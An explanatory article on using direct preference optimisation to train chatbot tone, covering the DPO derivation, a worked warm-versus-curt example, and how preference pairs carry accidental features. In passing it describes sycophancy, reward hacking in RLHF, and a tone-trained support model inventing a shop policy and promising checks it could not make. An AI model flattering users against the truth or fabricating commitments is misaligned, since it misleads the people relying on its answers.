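# Direct preference optimisation for chatbot tone: what preference pairs teach and how the reference model limits change

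## What preference training is and why it is used for tone

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for adjusting the behaviour of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It trains the model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two replies, one labelled better than the other. Training makes the better (chosen) reply more likely relative to the worse (rejected) one, and a frozen copy of the model is used to measure how far the model has changed. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), until then the usual way to train a model on people's preferences. Developers now use DPO to change how a chatbot sounds, among other things.

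### Tone, warmth, empathy and sycophancy

*Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of software that rewrites text in another style, treats style as the way a writer conveys meaning, with word choice and sentence structure helping to establish tone. UX Magazine, a trade publication for designers, defines tone more narrowly as an indication of how the speaker feels towards the reader, which fits chatbots better.

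Suppose a user writes, "I've failed my driving test for the second time. How soon can I take another?" A chatbot might reply, "You must wait ten working days. Book online." Or it might reply, "I'm sorry, that's a horrible thing to go through twice. You must wait ten working days, and you can book online." Both replies give the same facts in different tones.

The second reply is warmer. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer good intent. The paper's linguistic signs of warmth include expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal wording and validating language.

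Empathy requires more, because the response has to fit the person's situation. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, divide it into cognitive empathy, which is recognising what someone feels, and affective empathy, which is responding in a way that suits the feeling. A reply can identify a feeling correctly but convey no warmth, or sound supportive while misreading the situation, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If our learner driver had been glad to fail because passing would have meant driving a brother to work at five in the morning, "I'm sorry" would sound warm but misread the feeling.

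Bollepally and colleagues also found a gap of this kind in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state correctly identified which of ten emotions a text expressed in 63.6% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words. Yet the model's replies matched the user's emotion much less closely than the user's own message did, especially when the user was angry. This is weaker evidence of failed empathy than it may seem, because an appropriate reply to an angry person seldom expresses anger.

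Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose counting a reply as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue such as a belief or a self-image, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply a less reliable guide to the truth. If the learner adds that the examiner was obviously biased against them, and the chatbot agrees that the examiner was unfair, the reply meets all three conditions. The apology in the warm reply above meets none of them. Li and colleagues have tried their scheme on only 48 items, but it is useful here because it allows for a chatbot that is warm without being sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreeing with a false claim and praising the user as two separable kinds of sycophancy.

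The driving-test pair is an easy case because the facts stay the same when the tone changes, which doesn't always happen. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of the same rewriting field, warns against assuming that style and content vary independently, because changing a text's sentiment also changes some of its content. If somebody asks whether a changing mole needs a doctor, a gentler answer may also be less alarming, in which case the change of tone has altered the advice.

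### How a model assigns a probability to a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these. If a reply has three tokens, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 when their turns come, the reply has probability 0.09. In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$,

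$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Researchers call the model, seen as this probability distribution over replies, the policy, and write it $\pi$.

Multiplying many probabilities soon gives a number too small to handle easily. A reply of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Training therefore uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The probabilities of the three tokens above have natural logs, measured in nats, of −1.61, −0.69 and −0.11. These add up to −2.41, the log of 0.09. Two replies can then be compared by subtracting their log-probabilities, and a reply whose log-probability is 3 nats higher than another's is about 20 times as likely.

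Direct preference optimisation sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, including those in "ten working days" and "I'm sorry". The total doesn't distinguish the tokens that made the reply warm from those that made it correct.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer collects prompts with example replies, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to directly raise the log-probability of each reply. The model learns to imitate what the examples have in common. The data include no rejected replies, so the model gets no examples of what to avoid. Preference training typically starts from a model that has already been through SFT.

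### Why comparison suits tone

SFT can teach tone, so the case for comparisons is more modest than a claim that examples don't work. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote chatbot replies into warmer versions meant to carry the same content, then trained five models on them by SFT. Measured warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data, then levelled off.

Preference training is used for tone partly because comparing two replies takes less work than writing an example. Tone also has no single correct example, since many replies to the learner driver would be pleasantly warm. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and people make them readily about tone. When Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy, showed users two versions of four product websites that differed only in tone of voice, the users had very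 clear preferences, according to UX Magazine.

Scoring replies one at a time works less well than comparing them. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores. Their tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

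Pairing a preferred reply with a rejected one also narrows the features that might matter to those on which the two replies differ, which a single good example can't do. How far it narrows them depends on how the developer built the pair.

Judgements of tone are subjective, so a set of tone preferences records the taste of whoever made the choices. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On sentiment, they agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time.

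### The older route, and what DPO removed

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI made early use of human preferences to train a language model, and their first task was style. Labellers read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and picked the best, judging either by positive sentiment or by vivid physical description. A separate network, the reward model, then learned to score the continuations, giving higher scores to the ones people had picked. When labellers compare two replies, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 95% if A leads by three.

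In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the policy generated two million continuations, the reward model scored each one, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the same method for general instructions, with labellers ranking four to nine replies to each prompt.

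Left to itself, the reinforcement step goes wrong. A reward model is only an approximation of people's taste, fitted to the kind of text the original model writes, and a policy that chases its score without restraint ends up producing incoherent text. So Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen model from before the reinforcement step. The logarithm, called the log-ratio, measures how much more likely the reply is under the policy than under the reference. Beta ($\beta$) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

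The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference is the log-ratio averaged over replies the policy generates. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the policy generates more text that would be rare under the reference. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens. That is a third of a nat per token, so the trained model assigned a typical token of its own output about 1.4 times the probability the reference did. These ratios multiply over 24 tokens, making a typical continuation about 3,000 times as likely.

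For style, the labellers judged style alone, and the researchers wrote that they "rely on the KL term to encourage coherence and topicality". People's choices defined the tone, and the penalty was also supposed to keep everything else close to the reference model. This worked rather well on short continuations. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons produced no clear improvement.

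RLHF is cumbersome, though. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that PPO needs an extra network, the critic, to estimate how well a reply is going. With the policy, the reference and the reward model, that makes four networks. The policy also has to keep generating new text throughout training. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, calls RLHF "fiddly" and lists reward hacking (high scores for bad text) among its known failures.

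Rafailov and colleagues removed most of this machinery. They showed that, for the penalised objective above, beta times the log-ratio can serve as the score of a reply, so training doesn't need a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, also needs no critic and generates no new text during training. It uses only the policy, the reference policy, beta and a fixed file of preference pairs. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. With GPT-4 as judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO.

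### Who trains tone with DPO now

In its developer documentation, OpenAI recommends DPO for "generating chat messages with the right tone and style". OpenAI's longer guide, *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), recommends DPO for subjective preferences such as tone and politeness, and advises against using it to teach completely new tasks. The guide's worked example is a fictional company that wants a cheerful support assistant. OpenAI suggests first running SFT on some of the preferred replies, so that DPO only has to make finer adjustments.

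Few developers can still follow this advice on OpenAI's platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. Remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and every model tuned from them shut down on 14 January, so a new tone trained into either one at the deadline will be usable for only about a week.

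Other cloud companies offer DPO, but they disagree about what it is for. Microsoft lists style, tone and brand voice among DPO's uses, and its *DPO Fine-Tuning the Adventure Works Trail Guide* is a training exercise in repairing a hiking assistant's tone. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, assigns "specific style" to SFT in *Customization techniques* and keeps DPO for human preferences and undesirable outputs. SFT worked well for Ibrahim and colleagues, so the choice between the two methods is less clear-cut than any one vendor's table suggests.

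Anyone can download and modify open-weight models without a vendor's permission, and DPO has become a standard choice for developers who work with them. It can run on modest equipment. The experiments on emotional tone in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026) used a single H100 graphics processor and a ready-made DPO trainer. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used DPO as the first stage in giving three open-weight models 11 different personas, including a loving one and a sarcastic one. When asked where to buy steroids, the versions of Llama 3.1 8B shown in the paper all declined, each in its own manner. The large AI companies also train their assistants' characters but have not disclosed the full details, so it is unclear how much of a commercial chatbot's manner comes from DPO.

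All these developers rely on the approach that Ziegler and colleagues described in 2019, in which comparisons define the tone and a frozen model preserves everything else. In a summarising task from that work, the labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Tone pairs carry the same risk of teaching something unintended. The warm reply to the learner driver is more than twice as long as the flat one, so a model trained on many such pairs might learn to write longer replies as well as kinder ones.

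## How the loss turns a pair of replies into a change in the model

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss in a few lines of algebra from the penalised score that Ziegler and colleagues used, though the two look very different. The derivation shows why the loss includes a frozen model and what the method assumes. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, splits it into four steps: find the best policy for a given reward, rearrange the result to express the reward through the policy, substitute that into the Bradley–Terry model, and obtain the loss and its gradient.

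### The best policy for a given reward

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest penalised score on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over prompts $x$ and over replies $y$ that the policy itself generates.

If the policy could be any probability distribution whatever, this problem would have an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

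$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

We get the best policy $\pi^*$ by multiplying the reference's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. We then divide each product by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over every possible reply to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the model could answer our learner driver in only two ways, and the reference gives the curt reply 80% of the time and the warm one 20%. The warm reply has a reward of 1, the curt one has a reward of 0, and beta is 0.5. The warm reply's factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4, which turns 0.2 into 1.48, while the curt reply stays at 0.8. Dividing both by their sum gives the warm reply 65% and the curt one 35%. This result depends heavily on the reference probabilities. If the reference had given the warm reply only 0.1% of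 the time, the same reward would have raised it to only 0.7%.

No other policy can do better. Using the formula for $\pi^*$ to replace $r$, the penalised score of a single reply becomes

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. The rest of the score, averaged over the policy's replies, is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the score is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

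Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real chatbot because it is a sum over every possible reply, of every length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible replies of 20 tokens alone.

### The reward implied by a policy

Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

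A policy and a reference therefore determine the reward for which the policy is optimal, except for the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The rest of that reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a prompt-only term to a reward changes neither the choices the Bradley–Terry model predicts nor the best policy, so losing that term does no harm. They also prove that every reward can be written as beta times a log-ratio, up to a prompt-only term, provided the reference gives every reply a probability above zero. A policy can therefore represent any preferences that a separate reward model could.

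The implicit reward measures how much a reply's probability has changed from the reference model, so a high value doesn't mean that the policy is likely to give that reply. An excellent reply has an implicit reward of zero if its probability hasn't changed. The reward can also be large and positive for a reply that is still very rare, if it was far rarer under the reference model.

### From choices to a loss

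The third step puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. Write $y_w$ for the chosen reply and $y_l$ for the rejected one (winner and loser). The probability that a person picks $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y_w)}}{e^{\,r(x,y_w)}+e^{\,r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

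The preference model assumes that each reply has one score that holds for everybody, which is a strong assumption about tone. If half the labellers love an apology and the other half find it cloying, the preference model treats the replies with and without it as equally good, although no labeller does. The DPO survey by Liu and colleagues describes the more common case of an uneven split, in which training skews the language model towards the majority's preferences and neglects the minority's.

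Since only the difference between the two rewards matters, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The quantity that nobody could compute has gone, and what remains depends on the margin, $m$, which is the chosen reply's log-ratio minus the rejected reply's. If we write $\rho(y)$ for the log-ratio of a reply $y$, then

$$m=\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l),\qquad P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma(\beta m).$$

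Training then adjusts the policy's weights to make the labels in the file as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m).$$

The loss for a pair is the negative log of the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the pair's label. It is 0.693 when that probability is one half, 2.3 when it is a tenth, and close to zero when it is near one. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected replies under both the policy and the reference.

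### A warm reply and a curt one

In the learner driver example, the warm reply is chosen and the curt one is rejected. Invented but reasonable log-probabilities under the reference model would be −60 nats for the warm reply and −40 for the curt one. Every extra token lowers a reply's total log-probability, and the warm reply has nearly three times as many tokens, so its total can be lower even though its average token is more predictable.

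The policy starts as an exact copy of the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero, the implied preference is one half and the loss is 0.693. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that every pair begins with a zero margin, whatever probabilities the reference gives its two replies. Suppose training then moves the log-probability of the warm reply to −55 and that of the curt one to −52.

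| | Warm reply (chosen) | Curt reply (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference | −60 | −40 |
| Log-probability after training | −55 | −52 |
| Log-ratio | +5 | −12 |
| Implicit reward at beta 0.1 | +0.5 | −1.2 |

The margin is 5 − (−12) = 17 nats. Multiplying it by beta, which is 0.1 by default in the original paper, gives a difference in implicit reward of 1.7. The sigmoid converts that to an implied probability of about 0.85 that the chosen reply is preferred, and the loss has fallen to about 0.17.

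The DPO loss is now low, even though the curt reply is still more likely than the warm one. The gap in log-probability is 3 nats, which makes the curt reply about 20 times as likely, down from nearly 500 million times before training.

The fall in the curt reply's log-probability accounts for 12 of the margin's 17 nats. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the guide to a widely used piece of open-source training software, DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected replies less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

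### What each training step does

Training lowers the loss in many small steps. At each one the software computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. For one pair the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

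The bracket is a direction: it raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, sets how hard the step pushes. (Anyone checking the algebra should use the main text of the original paper or Lambert's lecture, because the paper's appendix prints the terms inside this sigmoid the wrong way round.)

In the worked pair, the factor starts at 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, and drops to about 0.015 when the margin reaches 17. If training had instead moved the margin to −17, the factor would have risen to 0.085. Pairs that the policy's implicit reward still ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight in the update, and pairs with a large positive margin get little. If a tone dataset contains many easy pairs that differ by an obvious "I'm sorry" and a few subtle ones, the subtle pairs will account for a growing share of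 the update as training goes on.

The gradient from a preference pair never quite reaches zero. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) solved the equation for an isolated pair and found that the margin grows without limit, but ever more slowly. Once the margin is large, each doubling of training time adds about 7 nats at a beta of 0.1. Their solution idealises training as a smooth process with only two possible replies, but their experiments on five model families showed the same slow, unbounded growth. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels contradict the rest, the margin instead settles at $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is about 17 nats when 15% of labels do so and beta is 0.1.

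The frozen reference model's probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the bracket and affect the gradient only through the factor in front. This restrains the policy less than the word "penalty" suggests. On a pair whose label never varies, the reference model only sets the point from which the margin is measured and doesn't pull the policy back. The push from that pair weakens as the margin grows.

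Even this weak restraint matters. Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the factor, simply raising the probability of the chosen reply and lowering that of the rejected one. A log-probability has no lower limit, so such training can keep lowering the rejected reply's probability indefinitely, and the model's general command of language suffers. Asked to summarise a Reddit post about a girlfriend who had stopped answering messages, the resulting model wrote "girl" and then repeated the word "when" over and over.

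### Training on the chosen replies alone

The obvious alternative to DPO is to run SFT on the warm reply alone. Its loss is $-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, which doesn't include the curt reply or the reference model. In the worked example, this loss would start at 60 and fall to 55 if training raised the warm reply's log-probability by the same 5 nats.

SFT can still make the curt reply rarer, because probabilities must add up to one, but the effect is weak and indirect. Xu and colleagues show that it shrinks quickly in their two-reply model. Once a rejected reply is rare, a further tenfold fall in its probability cuts SFT's downward push about a hundredfold, while DPO's push falls only about tenfold, before allowing for the fading factor. In a real model, SFT might even make the curt reply more likely. The two replies share the words "You must wait ten working days", and training the model to write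 them after an apology may also make it more likely to write them without one.

DPO subtracts the rejected reply's gradient from the preferred reply's, so what the replies share partly cancels and the update mostly reflects their differences. SFT trains on one reply at a time, so this cancellation doesn't happen. In the Reddit summarising test, Rafailov and colleagues found that further SFT on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve the model they started from.

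That result concerns the quality of summaries and shouldn't be generalised to tone, which Ibrahim and colleagues changed substantially with SFT alone. SFT and DPO also work together. When no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training one on the chosen replies and using it as the reference. In the learner driver example, this would raise the warm reply's log-probability from −60 before DPO began, leaving a smaller gap to close.

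### Why a lower loss may not mean a warmer chatbot

DPO computes its loss from log-ratios, but a chatbot's users see only replies drawn from the policy. The reply with the higher log-ratio may not be the one the policy is more likely to produce.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact loss a pair must reach for the policy to make the chosen reply at least as likely as the rejected one. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected reply minus its log-probability for the chosen one. The loss on the pair must be no higher than $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. In the worked pair, $c$ is 20 nats, so the threshold is about 0.127, equivalent to a margin of 20. Training stopped at a loss of 0.17, so the policy still makes the rejected reply more likely.

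If we swap the reference's two numbers, the warm reply starts at −40 and the curt one at −60. The warm reply is then 20 nats ahead before training begins, and a margin of 17 puts it 37 nats ahead. The loss is again 0.17. The same loss can therefore occur with a model that strongly favours the warm reply or one that still favours the curt reply, depending on where the reference started.

The usual training reports don't show the difference. Hugging Face's software logs a figure called "accuracies", the share of pairs in which the chosen reply has the higher implicit reward. The worked pair counts as a success, with +0.5 for the chosen reply and −1.2 for the rejected one. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that a correct ordering of implicit rewards doesn't guarantee a correct ordering of probabilities. Chen and colleagues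 found that DPO seldom reverses a wrong ordering.

If 85% of people prefer the warm reply, the original objective is best met by a margin of about 17, so a margin of that size doesn't show that training was too short. Chen and colleagues show that perfect training multiplies the reference's ratio of chosen to rejected by $\big(\alpha/(1-\alpha)\big)^{1/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of people who prefer the chosen reply. For the warm reply to become as likely as the rejected one here, $\alpha$ would have to be 88%. Most datasets record only one label per pair or a majority verdict, so the loss is calculated as if everyone preferred the warm reply, and the margin that would minimise it is infinite. The margin the model actually reaches then depends on how long the developer trains it and how the other pairs change the same weights.

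A more basic reason for the gap between loss and behaviour is that neither reply was ever likely to appear word for word. The curt reply's log-probability of −40 is a chance of about 4 in a billion billion, so a chatbot that answered this prompt a billion times a day would take over 600,000 years, on average, to produce it. Users notice the tone of the other replies the model might give, such as "Oh no, bad luck! You'll need to leave it ten working days", and none of those are in the file.

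Training on individual pairs changes a chatbot's tone because the same weights produce every reply. A step that makes "I'm sorry" more likely after news of a failed test will usually make similar openings more likely after similar news. Developers depend on this spread, but the loss doesn't measure it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) states that DPO optimises the relative margin and does not directly constrain how likely either reply is, or how probability moves among other outputs. A policy with the warm reply at −43 and the curt one still at −40 would have the same loss of 0.17, and so would one in which both replies had become less likely with the same relative margin.

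In the worked pair, the curt reply lost nearly all of its probability, and the warm reply gained less than a millionth of that amount. The rest went to replies outside the pair. Some of these may be warm, and others may be just as curt in different words or give the wrong waiting time, but the loss is the same whichever replies gain the probability. A chatbot could also become much warmer in its own words while the file's warm replies remained improbable and the loss barely changed.

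### What the calculation leaves out

A training example in Hugging Face's software contains only a preference pair. A sample record in its guide has the prompt "The sky is", with "blue" chosen and "green" rejected. There is no field for why the labeller made the choice or how strongly they felt about it, so a labeller who found a warm reply slightly nicer than a curt one produces the same record as a labeller who found the curt reply appalling.

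The word "empathy" enters the calculation only if it occurs in a prompt or a reply, even if the developer gave the labellers long instructions about it. Suppose three developers look at the driving-test pair. One wants empathy, another likes longer answers, and the third thinks a chatbot should open with an apology. All three choose the warm reply, so their records are identical and produce the same loss and the same gradient. Any difference between their final models must come from the rest of their data or from their settings.

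The loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so the gradient acts on all of them. The replies differ from the first word, where training makes "I'm" more likely and "You" less likely. Training also makes "ten working days" more likely after an apology and less likely after a bare "You must wait". These two effects on the waiting time partly cancel, to an extent that depends on the model. If the warm reply had wrongly said "five working days", the loss would not have penalised the error, and training would have made it more likely along with the apology.

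The loss includes only the prompts in the file. The objective at the start of the derivation included a penalty averaged over replies the policy generated, whereas DPO compares the policy with the reference only on the two written replies in each pair. If a company trains on complaints about late parcels, no term in the loss covers arithmetic or medical questions. Two policies that assign the same probabilities to every reply in the file have the same loss, even if one of them can no longer do arithmetic.

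The derivation doesn't show what happens on those other prompts, because its exact solution assumes a policy that can set the probability of every reply freely, while a real network has to extrapolate from limited data. Rafailov and colleagues left the question open but offered one early result. They took models trained on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and had them summarise news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for the PPO model's. DPO's training therefore carried over to a new kind of text at least as well as PPO's, though news articles are much closer to Reddit posts than sums are to complaints about parcels.

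## How pairs are built for tone, and what each pair teaches

A preference pair doesn't record the reason for its label, so the model learns any feature that consistently separates the chosen replies from the rejected ones, including features the developer never thought about. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) encountered this problem in *Style-Debiased DPO* while teaching a model new facts. They used reference answers as the chosen replies and the model's own answers as the rejected ones, to make its errors rarer. But about two thirds of the model's answers were correct and differed from the reference answers only in style. Ordinary DPO made these less likely along with the wrong ones, and accuracy didn't improve.

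A developer who trains for tone has the opposite problem: the style should change and the facts should stay put.

### Why any consistent difference counts

Suppose we describe each reply by a list of features, such as its number of tokens, emojis and apologies. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse a simplified policy whose log-ratio is a weighted sum of such features. Write $d_k$ for the amount of feature $k$ in the chosen reply minus the amount in the rejected one, and $w_k$ for the weight that training gives the feature. The margin of a pair is then

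$$m=\sum_k w_k\,d_k.$$

All the weights start at zero, so every pair at first pushes equally hard. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature across the whole file:

$$\Delta w_k\;\propto\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[d_k].$$

If the warm replies average one more apology and 13 more tokens than the curt ones, the first step raises the weights on apologies and length. If a feature is equally common in chosen and rejected replies, the differences average out to zero.

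Training can also give weight to a feature that doesn't differ on average between chosen and rejected replies. The two might be equally long overall, while the pairs with the biggest gap in warmth are also the ones in which the chosen reply is longer. Length then predicts part of what warmth predicts, so training gives some weight to length too. Both effects come from how the developer built the pairs, so adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove them. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) link both long-windedness and sycophancy in current models to this kind of learning in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*.

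*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* found that stronger accidental correlations in the training data often, but not always, made models worse, and that DPO was relatively robust on mathematical reasoning. Tone is probably more vulnerable to these correlations than mathematics, because friendliness consists largely of surface features such as greetings and exclamation marks.

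### OpenAI's brand-voice example

A quick way to produce tone pairs is to have one model answer every question twice under different system prompts, which are standing instructions given before the user's message. OpenAI's guide does this for a fictional company, Good Vibes Corp. GPT-4.1 mini expanded ten customer questions about deliveries, returns and warranties into 500, then answered each one as an "outrageously friendly and enthusiastic support agent" and again as a terse agent "with no empathy or politeness". The friendly answer became the chosen reply. The training file replaced both system prompts with a neutral one, so that the model would learn to be friendly without being told to.

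In the guide's example pair, a customer asks when a gadget ordered last week will arrive. The rejected reply is "Provide your order number for delivery status." The chosen reply opens with "Hey there, awesome friend!" and differs from the rejected one in much more than friendliness.

| Feature | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 48 words | 7 words |
| Emojis | 4 | 0 |
| Exclamation marks | 4 | 0 |
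| Words in capitals | "LOVE", "ASAP" | None |
| Greeting and thanks | Both | Neither |
| Offer of help | Yes | No |
| Request for details | Polite question | Command |
| Accepted details | Order number or email address | Order number |

Training reinforces each of these differences that recurs across the file. The last is a difference in content, because a customer who has lost the order number can act only on the friendly reply.

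Another table in the guide, for a more formal assistant, mixes tone and content further. When a user asks about an error, the chosen reply tells them to clear the cache and check the internet connection, while the rejected one suggests "Just reboot it, I guess." A model trained on such pairs would learn to give specific instructions as well as to sound professional. Few companies would object to that, but they couldn't attribute the result to tone alone.

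OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 mini on 400 of the 500 pairs, going through them twice with beta at 0.1, and kept 50 for validation and 50 for testing. GPT-4.1 graded the model's replies from 0 to 4, where 2 means pleasant and 3 means energetic and friendly. The average rose from 2.525 before training to 2.975 afterwards.

The grading rules reward some of the accidental features of the pairs. A reply needs at least one emoji, exclamation or upbeat phrase to score 3. To score 4, it needs several of them, along with clear empathy and proactive help. A model could therefore gain most of a point by adding punctuation.

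OpenAI did not measure accuracy, but the guide prints one reply from before training and one from after. A customer asks whether an order still in processing can be sent by faster delivery. The reply before training was that this depends on the store's policies. The reply after training included the words "there's a good chance we can upgrade your delivery speed" and a promise to check the order's status. It was also shorter (47 words against 63) and had no emojis, so greater length and emojis did not carry over in this example.

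The content changed, though. The original reply was true of almost any shop. The trained model guessed at a policy it had not been given and promised a check it could not make. This may have happened because only the friendly system prompt named a company to speak for. One reply is weak evidence, but a tone score would miss this kind of error.

OpenAI describes the dataset as an illustration and recommends thousands or tens of thousands of pairs for real use, but more pairs from the same two prompts would repeat the same differences. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that accidental features are more likely when a few pairs of models write all the data than when a large, varied pool of models does.

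Making the rejected reply ruder is unlikely to help either. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that, on general tasks, results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen replies and much less on that of the rejected ones. A deliberately rude rejected reply may add little except more accidental differences between the two replies.

System prompts can also bring the two replies closer together. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways of building pairs that teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. Either a person wrote the chosen refusal, or the model wrote it with a system prompt telling it to refuse. The developers adopted the second method, which has the advantage that the same model wrote both replies in a pair.

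### Rewriting a doctor's reply

Another method is to rewrite real replies. In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, Tsai and Chen (2025) took about 50,000 patient-doctor exchanges from a medical website. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite each patient's question to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and rewrite the doctor's answer to soothe that emotion while keeping the information. They used the soothing version as the chosen reply and the doctor's original as the rejected one.

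This design holds the medical content roughly constant, which OpenAI's isn't meant to do. But a language model wrote every chosen reply, while doctors on a website wrote the rejected ones, often very briefly. One doctor explained that a ruptured eardrum "heals like a skin that is cut heals". The pairs therefore also teach a preference for fluent, longer, machine-written prose over a doctor's own words.

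Tsai and Chen trained Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and had another model rate how empathetic, comforting and reassuring its replies were. DPO raised the average score from 0.54 to 0.67. SFT on the soothing replies reached 0.64, as did prompting the original model for emotional replies.

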